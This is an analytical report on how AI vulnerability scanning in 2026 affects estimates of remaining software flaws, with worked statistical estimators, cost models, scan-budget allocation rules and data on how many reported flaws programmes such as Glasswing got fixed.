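Optimists believe that existing code contains a limited number of flaws and that AI can work through most of them. Lbath and colleagues attribute this view to Heather Adkins, a senior security executive at Google, and to an account of the Linux kernel maintainers' 2026 summit. Mozilla's Bobby Holley also expects the surge to end. These forecasts assume that vulnerabilities are sparse, meaning few enough that each repair noticeably reduces the number left.

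The rise in records during 2026 doesn't contradict the optimists, because a first sweep of old code should produce one. Projects that AI has already searched several times are a better test, and curl, one such project, is evidence against a quick end. New finds were still arriving more than a year after the first AI finds, and in October Stenberg saw no prospect of the flood easing within several months. But the optimists could reply that severe flaws matter most, and curl has had only one of those in 2026.

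Chauvin gives the most specific estimate. He thinks Mythos Preview, earlier models and other methods such as fuzzing have together probably found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code Mythos Preview reviewed. If so, 20% to 30% remain, and no later model could find as many old flaws in that code as have already been found.

He argues that most vulnerabilities had gone undiscovered mainly because searching took so much labour. Attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the available code, which he calls sparse sampling. AI makes it possible to examine nearly all of it. He also thinks most severe vulnerabilities are easy to recognise for anyone looking for them in the right piece of code. His main exceptions are use-after-free flaws, errors that depend on precise timing, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

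The evidence from individual projects is mixed. The high-severity flaw in curl was a use-after-free, one of Chauvin's exceptions, and a single flaw couldn't disprove his estimate of 70% to 80% anyway. The radare2 results are harder to reconcile with his reasoning, because if most flaws were easy for a model to recognise, the earlier search with OpenAI's tools should have left far fewer than 372. However, that search may have covered only part of the code, and many of the 372 may not have been severe. Mythos Preview also didn't carry out the earlier search, so the radare2 results are better evidence about Chauvin's general argument than about his estimate.

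In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, doubts that fixing vulnerabilities one at a time is a good solution. He argues that large numbers of vulnerabilities share a cause, and that developers should remove it. He describes an old web application in which every database query let attackers insert their own commands. The team wrote one safe function for queries, moved all existing queries to it, and banned any other method. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept developers from reintroducing them.

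The number of vulnerabilities settles at I/r, where I is the inflow of new vulnerabilities and r is the removal rate. Fixing bugs faster raises r and can bring the number down, but the faster fixing has to continue indefinitely to keep it there. Gaynor's approach, which bans the unsafe method, removes a whole group of vulnerabilities at once, lowers I, and keeps working with little further effort.

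Both radare2 and curl offer some support for this. Anthropic's suggested patches for radare2 often fixed a symptom and left similar bugs nearby, which is one reason the list kept growing. In curl, the Mythos Preview report attributed the lack of memory-safety findings partly to general protections, such as limits on buffer size. Those protections did not stop the use-after-free that OSS Scanner found later. Stenberg's team has been replacing the kind of internal pointer involved in that bug with identifiers that curl looks up each time, which should prevent more such mistakes. But the team has no plan to rewrite curl in a memory-safe language, so some of the inflow will continue.

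Lbath and colleagues also count Stenberg among those who argue that fixing bug by bug does not converge, but his own position is less definite. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Approaching zero bugs?* that curl was not close to running out of bugs, that tools would keep improving, and that fixes and new features would keep adding mistakes. He did not rule out that curl might eventually run out, and he has said he wants AI scans to continue until they stop finding new problems.

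He proposed two signs that the end was near: newly reported vulnerabilities should be getting younger, and the rate of bug fixes should drop. Neither had happened by April. The rate of bug fixes has since fallen, from about 5.8 bugs of all kinds per day before curl's April release to 4.9 before the June release and 4.3 before the September one. But vulnerability reports were taking up almost all of Stenberg's working time in May, and the maintainers rested for part of July, so the slower pace may show only that they had less time to fix bugs.

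## How can one estimate how many vulnerabilities remain?

Repeated searches of the same code give some idea of how many vulnerabilities remain. If two independent searches find mostly the same flaws, there are probably few others of similar difficulty, whereas little overlap suggests there are many. But very hard flaws rarely turn up in either search, so most estimates are too low. A realistic goal is to estimate a minimum for the total and the chance that the next find will be new.

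| Method | Data it needs | What it estimates | Effect if some flaws are much harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture–recapture | Flaws that two searches both found | Total number of flaws | Usually too low |
| Good–Turing | Flaws found only once | Chance that the next find is new | Small, but a low chance can hide many hard flaws |
| Chao's formula | Flaws found once and twice | Minimum total | Can be far below the true total |
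| Bug age | Date each flaw entered the code | Whether old flaws are running out | Too optimistic, because unfound flaws have no recorded age |
| Planted bugs | Share of planted flaws found | Share of real flaws found | Too optimistic if planted flaws are easier |

### Capture–recapture

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed counting vulnerabilities with a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. The biologists catch and mark n₁ frogs, release them, and later catch n₂ frogs, of which m have marks. The marked share of the second catch, m/n₂, should be about the same as the marked share of the whole pond, n₁/N. The total is therefore

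N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If the biologists mark 41 frogs and later catch 62, six of which are marked, the pond has about 424 frogs. For small numbers, Geer recommends (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 377.

For software, the two catches are two searches of the same code, and m is the number of flaws found in both. Geer suggested starting with three or more independent teams, each trying to break into the same system with its owner's permission.

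The method assumes that the number of flaws stays the same, that the searches are independent, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and each of two scanners has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one.

Each scanner finds about 80 easy flaws and 18 hard ones, or 98 in all. Their findings overlap on about 64 easy flaws but, on average, fewer than one hard one. The formula therefore gives an estimated total of about 149 flaws, when there are actually 1,000. Together the scanners find about 132 different flaws, so an analyst would conclude that fewer than 20 were left, when the real number is about 868.

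The error grows with the inequality of the detection rates. If both scanners have the same rate for each flaw, the estimate is about

N / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the rates divided by their average. In the example, c² is about 5.7, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 6.7.

Using two very different scanners can improve the estimate, as long as the flaws that are easy to find differ between them. If the second scanner had an 80% chance of finding each of 100 random flaws, rather than the same 100 as the first, both would find only about ten of the same flaws and the estimate would be about right. If each scanner mostly found flaws the other missed, the overlap would be even smaller and the estimate would be too high.

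Geer also cites a remedy from Vander Wiel and Votta, who studied the method's use in design reviews in 1993. They advised sorting flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately. In the example, this gives the right total for the easy flaws, 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. But there is about a 70% chance that the scanners find no hard flaws in common, in which case the formula divides by zero.

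A related approach, the removal method, needs only one scanner. Developers fix the flaws it finds, then run it again for the same length of time. If the two searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, the original total is about n₁²/(n₁ − n₂). In the example, the second search finds about 34 flaws, and the estimate is again 149. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, apply this formula to an AI scanner that finds 800 flaws and then 720, which implies a total of 8,000. These figures are hypothetical, so the calculation is not evidence for their claim that vulnerabilities are plentiful.

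The removal method can also overestimate the total, because some language models stop after reporting a few flaws in a file. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one older model found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one each, but only 39% in files with nine. If developers fix the first few, the model may report just as many on its next search. The formula would then give an enormous total, even for a file with only nine flaws.

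With three or more searches, statisticians can allow for some dependence between them. But Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that these estimates still depend on an assumption that no one can check from the data. He used capture–recapture to estimate how many AI agents' actions were missing from simulated logs. In one environment, his 95% intervals contained the true number in about 95% of trials when records had exact IDs, but in only 40% when he matched them by what each action did. Bug reports pose a similar problem, because someone has to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

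### What can flaws found only once tell us?

Running a scanner more than twice gives more information. Let n be the total number of finds, counting repeats, and f₁ the number of flaws that turned up in exactly one run. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking the Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next find is new as

f₁ / n

The statistician Anne Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the total number of flaws. If t runs have found S different flaws, of which f₂ turned up in exactly two runs, the bound is

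S + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Both formulas rely on the flaws that were hardest to find, because these most resemble the ones still missing. The table shows their estimates for the same 1,000 flaws, using the average result for each number of runs.

| Runs | Different flaws found | Found once | Found twice | Good–Turing chance that the next find is new | Chao's estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
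| 2 | 132 | 67 | 64 | 34% | 149 |
| 5 | 186 | 84 | 9 | 17% | 515 |
| 10 | 265 | 150 | 14 | 15% | 1,000 |

After two runs, the true chance that the next find is new is about 21%, so the Good–Turing figure is too high. From five runs on, the Good–Turing figure is almost exactly right. Chao's estimate starts at the capture–recapture figure and reaches the true total by the tenth run, because by then the flaws found once or twice are almost all hard ones, and all the hard flaws in this example are equally hard.

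Real programs probably also contain flaws that are much harder to find. Suppose this one had another 9,000 flaws, each with a 0.01% chance of discovery per run. Ten runs would find about nine of them, and Chao's estimate would rise only to about 1,100, although the true total would be 10,000. The estimate is also sensitive to chance. If 10 flaws had turned up twice in the original example instead of 14, the estimate would have been about 1,280. With 18, it would have been about 830.

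False alarms can make the estimate too high. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran AI models five times on small JavaScript programs. The models produced 161 different reports that matched nothing on a reference list; 80 appeared in one run and 24 in two. Chao's formula would give a total of about 268. But these reports may include many false alarms, and a flaw reported by several models was counted once for each. By contrast, 134 of the 158 reports that matched the list appeared in all five runs.

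### How well do these formulas work for fuzzing?

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both formulas to fuzzing. They come from ecology, where biologists use the number of species they have seen once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. Böhme treated each test input as an animal and each path through the program as a species. He counted paths because crashes are too rare to show much progress.

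In one test, he ran a fuzzer on an image library called libjpeg-turbo:

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths reached by exactly one input | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 78% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 98% |

The fuzzer found no crashes, so any crash would count as a new path. The chance that the next input reveals a detectable bug is therefore at most the chance of a new path. This limit doesn't rule out bugs that the fuzzer would soon find. For example, a bug that one input in 10 million triggers would be well within the limit, but the fuzzer is fast enough to find it in about two more hours, on average.

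The estimate at 12 hours was also too high. It implied about 6,400 paths, while the results after a week implied about 5,400. Chao's formula assumes that detection rates stay fixed, but a fuzzer keeps adding useful inputs to its pool, which makes some paths easier to reach.

For libxml2, a library that reads XML files, early estimates were too low. Estimates made after six hours implied an average total of about 8,900 paths, but the fuzzer had found about 10,800 after 800 hours. Böhme attributes the error to a large number of rare paths, some much harder to reach than others.

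These estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that its tools can recognise. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that later work by Böhme and others found that existing methods greatly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs in fuzzing. A fair test needs programs whose true totals are known. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to generate such programs and test 12 estimators on them.

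### Do AI scanners find the same flaws?

A study of one real program suggests that repeated runs of an AI model miss many of the same flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each and confirmed 265 separate flaws. Depending on the combination, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either run turned up in both.

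An analyst with access to only one model who applied capture–recapture to these figures would have thought the search was far more complete than it was. If two runs found the same number of flaws, a 35% overlap would imply that together they had found about 77% of all the flaws, and an 83% overlap would imply about 99%. But the best pair of runs found only 60% of the 265 known flaws, and the true total may be much higher.

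Using different models helped, since 14% of the flaws turned up with only one model. But all 24 combinations used the same pattern-matching step to choose which files to examine. None of them was likely to find a flaw in a file that this step skipped, so even their combined results could not show how many such flaws there were.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI tools had already found. Because the total is known, the results provide another check on capture–recapture. Given a short summary of the code, the two weakest models found 38 and 40 of the vulnerabilities in four passes each. All ten models had 21 finds in common, so these two shared at least 21. Capture–recapture would therefore estimate the total as at most 38 × 40 / 21, or about 72, instead of 95.

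The typical model found 81% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities but only 31% of those in C, and nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C. Estimating each language separately would remove some of this inequality. The benchmark probably understates the number of very hard flaws, because it includes only ones that an AI tool had already found and because the models were told which files to examine.

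Other evidence on how much AI scanners overlap is mixed. *QuiLL* (2025) reports that different models largely detected the same vulnerabilities, but Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes two models that each succeeded where the other failed on the same files. Capture–recapture would underestimate the total with models like those in *QuiLL* and overestimate it with the two that Semgrep describes.

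Even a single model's results can vary a lot between runs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical runs. zkSecurity cites a 2025 test by Sean Heelan in which OpenAI's o3 model found a known Linux kernel flaw in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have a 57% chance of finding it at least once. But the chance that two given runs both find it is under 1%, so flaws like this hardly affect an estimate based on how many flaws both runs find.

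### Are the remaining flaws getting younger?

A simpler test is whether the age of newly reported vulnerabilities is falling, which is the first of Stenberg's two signs that few remain. Tools that can find nearly everything should soon run out of old flaws and find only those that developers have just added.

The curl project records when each vulnerability entered its code, and neither the average nor the median age had started to fall by April 2026. Stenberg warned that data from one project are very weak evidence. Both figures also change slowly, because they cover every vulnerability curl has published. The April release fixed eight vulnerabilities, bringing the total to 188, so even if all eight had been brand new, the average age would have fallen by only about 4%. Plotting each year's reports separately would show a change sooner.

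Several other things could affect the ages:

- A new tool may suddenly find many old flaws. The average age would then rise at first, even as the number of flaws fell.
- Developers who scan new code before releasing it catch young flaws early. Those flaws never enter the record, so the rest look older.
- Faster development, or faulty fixes, can add many new flaws. The average age would then fall even if all the old flaws were still there.
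- A scanner may have found all the old flaws it can. It would then report only new ones, while older flaws that it cannot recognise stayed in the code.

Because of the last possibility, a fall in the age of discovered flaws would show at most that this kind of search had run out of old flaws to find. A steady stream of old flaws, like the one Lbath and colleagues found across software in 2026, is better evidence that old flaws remain.

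The ages of vulnerabilities when they are fixed can also give a rough estimate of the total. If developers add and remove flaws at the same steady rate, the number present is about the number fixed per year times their average age when fixed. A project that fixes 100 a year, at an average age of five years, has about 500. This method fails when scanning suddenly speeds up. If repairs jumped to 250 a year, the average age would still be about five years at first, so the formula would give 1,250 when there were only 500. The estimate also leaves out flaws that nobody ever finds.

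### Can planted bugs measure what a scanner misses?

One can estimate how many flaws a program has by planting some more and measuring what share of them a scanner finds. If the scanner finds a share r of the planted flaws and n real ones, the program had about n/r real flaws, provided that both kinds are equally easy to find. The planted flaws play the same role as the marked frogs in a mark-and-recapture estimate of a frog population.

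Aggarwal and Singh describe results from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The best systems found 37% of the planted flaws in 2024 and 86% in 2025, when they also found 18 real flaws. The formula would imply about 21 real flaws in all, leaving only three undiscovered, which is hard to believe of large open-source programs. The planted flaws were probably easier to find than real ones, or the teams had built their systems mainly to find planted flaws.

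Putting known flaws back into a program does not solve this problem, because known flaws include too many that are easy to find. In the example with 1,000 flaws, one scan finds 98. If developers put those 98 back and scanned again, the scanner would find about 66% of them, and the formula would again give 149. Public flaws and their fixes may also be in the model's training data.

Artificial flaws are not always easier for AI, however. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), models had more difficulty with artificial vulnerabilities than with real ones, although they were repairing the flaws rather than finding them. The number of planted flaws per file matters too. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) reports that detection is nearly perfect when a file has one vulnerability but collapses as the number grows. A test with one planted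 flaw per file could therefore greatly overstate how well a scanner does on files with many.

### What would a scanning programme have to publish?

For outsiders to estimate how many flaws remain, a programme would have to publish:

- the exact version of the code, and which files and configurations it searched
- every run, including those that found nothing, with the model, harness, instructions and computing time
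- a table of which runs found which flaws, using anonymous numbers for any that developers have not yet fixed
- its rules for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw, and how many reports human reviewers checked and rejected
- the type and severity of each flaw, and the date it entered the code
- the share of planted flaws it found, for each type of flaw.

Programmes often discard repeated finds, the data that would most help outsiders estimate how many flaws remain. Some scanners skip flaws they have already reported, and Anthropic has removed duplicates from its totals. Stenberg says curl now receives very detailed duplicate reports, which he takes as a sign that people are using AI. The project could publish how many people reported each flaw, though some of them may have used the same model.

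A programme worried about helping attackers could start by scanning one unchanged version of the code ten times and publishing only how many confirmed flaws turned up in exactly one run, exactly two runs, and so on. These counts would be enough for both Good–Turing and Chao's formula, without revealing where any of the flaws are.

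## Where should a limited scanning and repair budget go?

The next dollar should go wherever it removes the most expected harm. Another scan of the most important codebase may find little, because people may have already searched it thoroughly. The money may be better spent on repairs than on another scan, because AI tools now send many open-source projects more reports than their maintainers can handle, and attackers can still exploit flaws that nobody fixes.

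### A rule for the next $1,000

The expected benefit of each dollar is roughly

n × H × r / c

- n is the number of new serious flaws that the next block of effort should find. For a small block, this is close to the chance of a new find.
- H is the harm from each flaw if it stays in the code: the damage an attack would do, times the chance that attackers use it.
- r is the chance that a working fix reaches users in time.
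- c is the cost, including the time people spend checking and repairing.

Suppose a serious flaw in codebase A would do ten times as much harm as one in codebase B. People have scanned A many times, and the next $1,000 of scanning would find only 0.2 serious flaws there. Nobody has scanned B, where the next $1,000 would find five. If each flaw in A counts as ten, scanning A offers 2 units of benefit and scanning B offers 5, so the money should go to B first. B remains the better choice until its yield falls below two flaws per $1,000. If each $1,000 finds 20% fewer flaws than the one before, B's yields are 5, 4, 3.2, 2.56, 2.05 and 1.64, so B gets $5,000 before any money goes to A.

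So knowing that most of the harm is in A isn't enough to decide what to scan next. A would come first from the start only if it were more than 25 times as important as B. The order can also change when a new scanner has different blind spots, because it could find many more flaws in A while doing no better in B.

So far, we have assumed that both projects are equally likely to fix what the scanner finds. If A's maintainers fix 90% of reported flaws and B's fix 10%, A's benefit is 1.8 and B's is only 0.5, so A should now come first. B keeps its lead only if its fix rate is more than 40% of A's.

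The rule should also leave out flaws that someone else would soon have reported anyway. Lbath and colleagues mention a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. Such duplicate reports are probably most common in famous projects, which is another reason the next scan of a famous project may add less than you would expect from its importance.

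### What does a scan cost?

Model usage is now a small part of the cost of fixing a vulnerability. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a simple formula for the cost of generating possible findings:

q × (T_in × r_in + T_out × r_out) + C_tools

Here q is the number of runs, T_in and T_out are the numbers of tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and writes per run, r_in and r_out are the prices per token read and written, and C_tools is the cost of computing for builds and tests. Claude Opus 4.6 is listed at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

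At those prices, reading a million lines of code once costs about $50, if a line averages ten tokens. But an agent rereads code as it follows connections and writes tests. If it reads each line 20 times on average and writes four million tokens, the scan costs about $1,100, not counting tools. The cheapest model listed, Haiku 4.5, would cost a fifth as much but might find less.

Published costs vary widely because projects differ in size and in how many flaws they have:

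- Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 report by Brown, of the security company RunSybil, on reproducing top results from the AI Cyber Challenge with publicly available models for $600.
- In Anthropic's smart-contract experiment, one agent's search cost only $1.22 per contract, but about $1,740 for each flaw it found.
- The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws. Spread over those flaws, the project's usage credits of up to $100 million come to about $775 each. The true figure could be lower if partners left credits unused, or higher if they paid for more usage themselves.

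These figures exclude the cost of repair. Pesoli and colleagues add separate costs for checking each candidate, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing it. The table applies their approach to 100 candidates, 80 of them real vulnerabilities, with invented working times and a wage of $100 an hour.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | $20 of computing per candidate | $2,000 |
| Checking all 100 candidates | 2 hours each | $20,000 |
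| Writing fixes and tests for 80 real flaws | 3 hours each | $24,000 |
| Maintainers' review and release work | 4 hours per real flaw | $32,000 |
| Total | | $78,000 |

The total comes to $975 per confirmed flaw, less than 3% of which is for scanning. Pesoli and colleagues divide the total by the number of confirmed flaws, which understates the cost per fix when some flaws stay unfixed. If maintainers did all this work but released fixes for only 20 of the 80 flaws, each fix would cost $3,900. Free scanning would save $100 per fix, while doubling the number of fixes released would save $1,950.

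A better scanner can still save money by reducing human work. Pesoli and colleagues argue that evidence of how the program behaves, such as an input that triggers the flaw, shortens both checking and review. A scanner that relies on superficial warning signs adds to that work, because it produces more candidates without finding many more real flaws.

### Deep scans, broad scans, new code or hot spots?

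A scanning team can choose among four broad policies, each of which suits a different kind of skew.

| Policy | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scan critical code deeply | A few codebases account for most of the harm | Each pass finds less than the one before |
| Scan everything once | Some flaws are much easier to find than others, and much code is unsearched | Hard flaws remain |
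| Scan each new change | New code has most of the flaws | Old flaws remain |
| Scan predicted hot spots | A few identifiable files have many more flaws per line | The prediction may mostly pick long files |

Scanning many codebases has a larger advantage over repeatedly scanning one when some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others. Suppose ten equally important codebases have 20 vulnerabilities each, and the budget covers ten passes. If each pass has a 10% chance of finding any given vulnerability in the codebase it scans, one pass over each codebase finds 20 on average, while ten passes over a single codebase find 13. If the rates are skewed as in the earlier example, with four easy vulnerabilities and 16 hard ones in each codebase, one pass over each still finds 20 on average, but ten passes over one codebase find fewer than eight.

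Scanning should be more concentrated, however, when vulnerabilities in some codebases would do more harm than in others. If one of the ten codebases is five times as important as the others, the first seven passes should go to it and the last three to other codebases. If it is ten times as important, it should get all ten passes. Deep scanning therefore makes sense for software like a widely used encryption library, even when further passes rarely find anything.

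A broad scan also removes the flaws that an attacker with similar tools would find most easily. Attackers can afford to attack many targets too. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Gambit Security about AI agents that broke into hundreds of online retailers at a cost of $25 per target.

Scanning new changes costs little because most code stays the same from week to week. A full scan of the million-line project costs $1,100. If developers change 2,000 lines a week and the scanner also reads ten times as much surrounding code, each weekly scan costs about $24, so a year of weekly scans costs little more than one full scan. The developers who just wrote the code can also fix it before release, which raises r, and users don't have to install an update.

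Evidence from Google and OpenBSD conflicts on whether new code has most of the flaws, and many severe flaws reported in 2026 were at least ten years old. Scanning code changes therefore works best after at least one scan of the old code.

Hot-spot prediction seems to save the least money, because the files it flags tend to be long and the cost of an AI scan depends mainly on the number of lines. Prediction could be more useful for deciding which code should get limited human attention or searches that are too expensive to run everywhere.

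A team can also use these policies in sequence. A cheap scan of every project gives a first estimate of each one's yield, and the team can then use the rule to decide which projects to search more deeply. After that, it can scan changes as they arrive and rescan the critical code when a substantially different scanner becomes available.

### How many reported flaws get fixed?

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* described verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities as the new limit on progress. Lbath and colleagues compared how often reports from different programmes led to fixes. They separated curated reports, which finders select and send in small numbers, from reports sent in bulk.

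| Programme | Type of report | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into developers' own work | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's research team | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, a Linux kernel fuzzer | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
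| Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI agent, on the bounty site HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

The low share for bulk reports predates AI scanning, since syzbot's figures are from 2019 to 2023. A lack of checking doesn't fully explain it, because outside firms confirmed 1,871 of Anthropic's findings before they went to maintainers, who had still fixed only a quarter. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the severity and age of their reports.

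Anthropic's figures are probably low partly because many of its reports are recent. Garrity counted about 2,300 reported findings in Anthropic's public ledger in early September, including those already fixed. By November there were about 5,100, so more than half may have been less than two months old. Lbath and colleagues studied a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, and found that the median time to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. At that pace, many of Anthropic's reports would still be unfixed even if maintainers eventually dealt with all of them.

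Bulk reporting can still produce more fixes in total. The five bulk entries in the table led to 3,433 fixes, and the three curated programmes led to 469. But the bulk programmes sent almost five reports for every fix, compared with 1.1 for the curated ones. Curated reporting therefore makes more sense unless maintainers have time to review the extra reports.

Small programmes can be selective. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Glasswing* that his AI-assisted programme checked and reported 120 findings in 15 projects, 80% of which have been fixed. He says that checking each finding limits how many the programme can report. Anthropic faces the same limit on a much larger scale. By October it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

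*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who opt in. This gets reports out faster, but maintainers then have to check the reports as well as write the fixes. In the cost example, the checking would add $20,000 of work for every 100 candidates.

### What should maintainers fix first?

More scanning can still help when maintainers have a backlog, because they can fix a dangerous new flaw before the minor ones already waiting. How much it helps depends on how unevenly harm is spread across flaws and how well people can rank flaws by harm. In the earlier lognormal example, maintainers who could fix only one flaw in five would prevent 81% of the damage if they picked the worst ones, but only about 20% if they picked at random.

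AI severity ratings may not be good enough to decide which findings to fix first. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. If nine in ten findings are rated that severe, the rating barely helps anyone choose between them. Outside security firms agreed with Claude much more often, giving the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases on Anthropic's dashboard, so some of the disagreement may come from maintainers' own rules about what counts as severe in their project.

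CISA has moved closer to ranking repairs by expected harm. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a June 2026 directive to US federal agencies bases the urgency of a repair on how exposed the system is, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. All four factors are relevant to estimating H, and exploit prediction scores could refine the estimate.

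Shorter deadlines will make the order of repairs more important. For reports from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day deadline with a target of publishing details 30 days after reporting a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days after reporting any other, or sooner if a patch comes out. If fixes kept taking a median of about 100 days, many flaws would become public before a fix existed, and a scan that overloaded maintainers could increase the harm. To reduce this risk, the policy allows short extensions, and Anthropic seeks a pace that maintainers can sustain before sending them large numbers of reports.

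Lbath and colleagues conclude that funders should spend more on review, patches and backports (fixes adapted to older versions) than on finding more vulnerabilities. They present this as a deduction that has not been tested against public records, but it fits the cost example, in which making scanning free would barely lower the cost of a fix. Central coordination could also reduce duplicated work. Moussouris describes a US federal clearinghouse meant to coordinate scanning, check findings and set repair priorities, but questions whether it will fix the weaknesses in the process.

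### Has Glasswing led to 217 fixes or 629?

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 vulnerabilities as patched. A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger and called the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen found that these 217 are a subset of the 629.

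The dashboard counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched. The ledger shows a finding's details only when its disclosure period ends. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* quotes the policy in force in June, under which Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. A recently patched flaw can therefore count towards the dashboard's 629 without having the "fixed" label.

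This delay can't explain the whole gap. In early September the dashboard showed 421 flaws as patched, but more than 45 days later the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches and allows exceptions to its usual schedule, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

The choice of figure changes the trend as well as the total. VulnCheck reports 15 new fixes between September and November, while the dashboard total rose by 208. VulnCheck also compares its 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, most of which maintainers have never received. The 629 patched flaws are about 12% of the 5,087 reported, which is still low.

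The ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates are mainly evidence of repeated work within Anthropic's programme, because Anthropic uses that label when a finding turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck instead treats them as a sign that other people found and fixed flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Garrity does have some evidence of the problem he describes, since maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed findings before Anthropic reported them.

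Both totals cover only reports to open-source maintainers, so they exclude what Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. The count of 129,000 verified flaws suggests that most of the project's finds came from outside the open-source programme, but it is not known how many of those the partners have fixed.

### Can AI write the fixes?

AI can write many useful patches, but someone still has to check that they work. Lbath and colleagues count a patch as correct only if it removes the root cause without breaking the software, so passing the existing tests and blocking the original attack is not enough. Fixes by human developers also fall short of this standard. In an older study cited in the paper, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

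A 2026 study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at the password-manager company 1Password concludes that AI patches for complex, novel vulnerabilities are often "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". Such a patch can be worse than none if it leads developers to close the report and stop looking. In an extreme example, a suggested fix for curl would have introduced the flaw it described.

Other results are more encouraging. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from one programme and every Linux kernel backport that one AI agent submitted. Developers later withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes that OpenAI's Defense Factory system produced for partners. These results may be consistent with the 1Password study. A backport adapts an existing fix, which is easier than repairing a complex new flaw, and developers are unlikely to withdraw a patch that runs smoothly but leaves part of the flaw in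 place.

Checking patches with another model helps but doesn't yet replace human review. On one benchmark, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. The security company Endor Labs argues in a September report, cited by Lbath and colleagues, that better models are making patch review more expensive.

Users then have to install the fix. Verizon reported that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Suppose a quarter of reports lead to a fix, 93% of fixes are complete, and 26% of users install them in time. The chance that a given user ends up protected, r, is then about 6%. If a curated report has a 94% chance of leading to a fix, the same share of fixes are complete, and the program updates 90% of its users automatically, r is about 79%. That 13-fold difference would outweigh a tenfold difference in importance between two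 codebases.

### When is it better to remove a whole class of flaws?

Fixing flaws one at a time works well when a few unrelated flaws account for most of the harm and people can find them. Removing a whole class of flaws, as Gaynor recommends, is better when many flaws share a cause, or when many are too hard to find.

Suppose a library has 200 memory errors and developers add 20 a year, for a total of 300 over five years. If scanning finds half of them and each fix costs $1,000, the owner spends $150,000 and still has 150 errors. Rewriting the library in a memory-safe language for the same $150,000 would prevent nearly all 300, although it might introduce other mistakes. If the library had only 20 memory errors and gained no more, fixing half would cost $10,000, and a rewrite would be hard to justify on security grounds alone.

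Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for measures of this kind. None of the underlying studies tested a measure against attackers who use AI.

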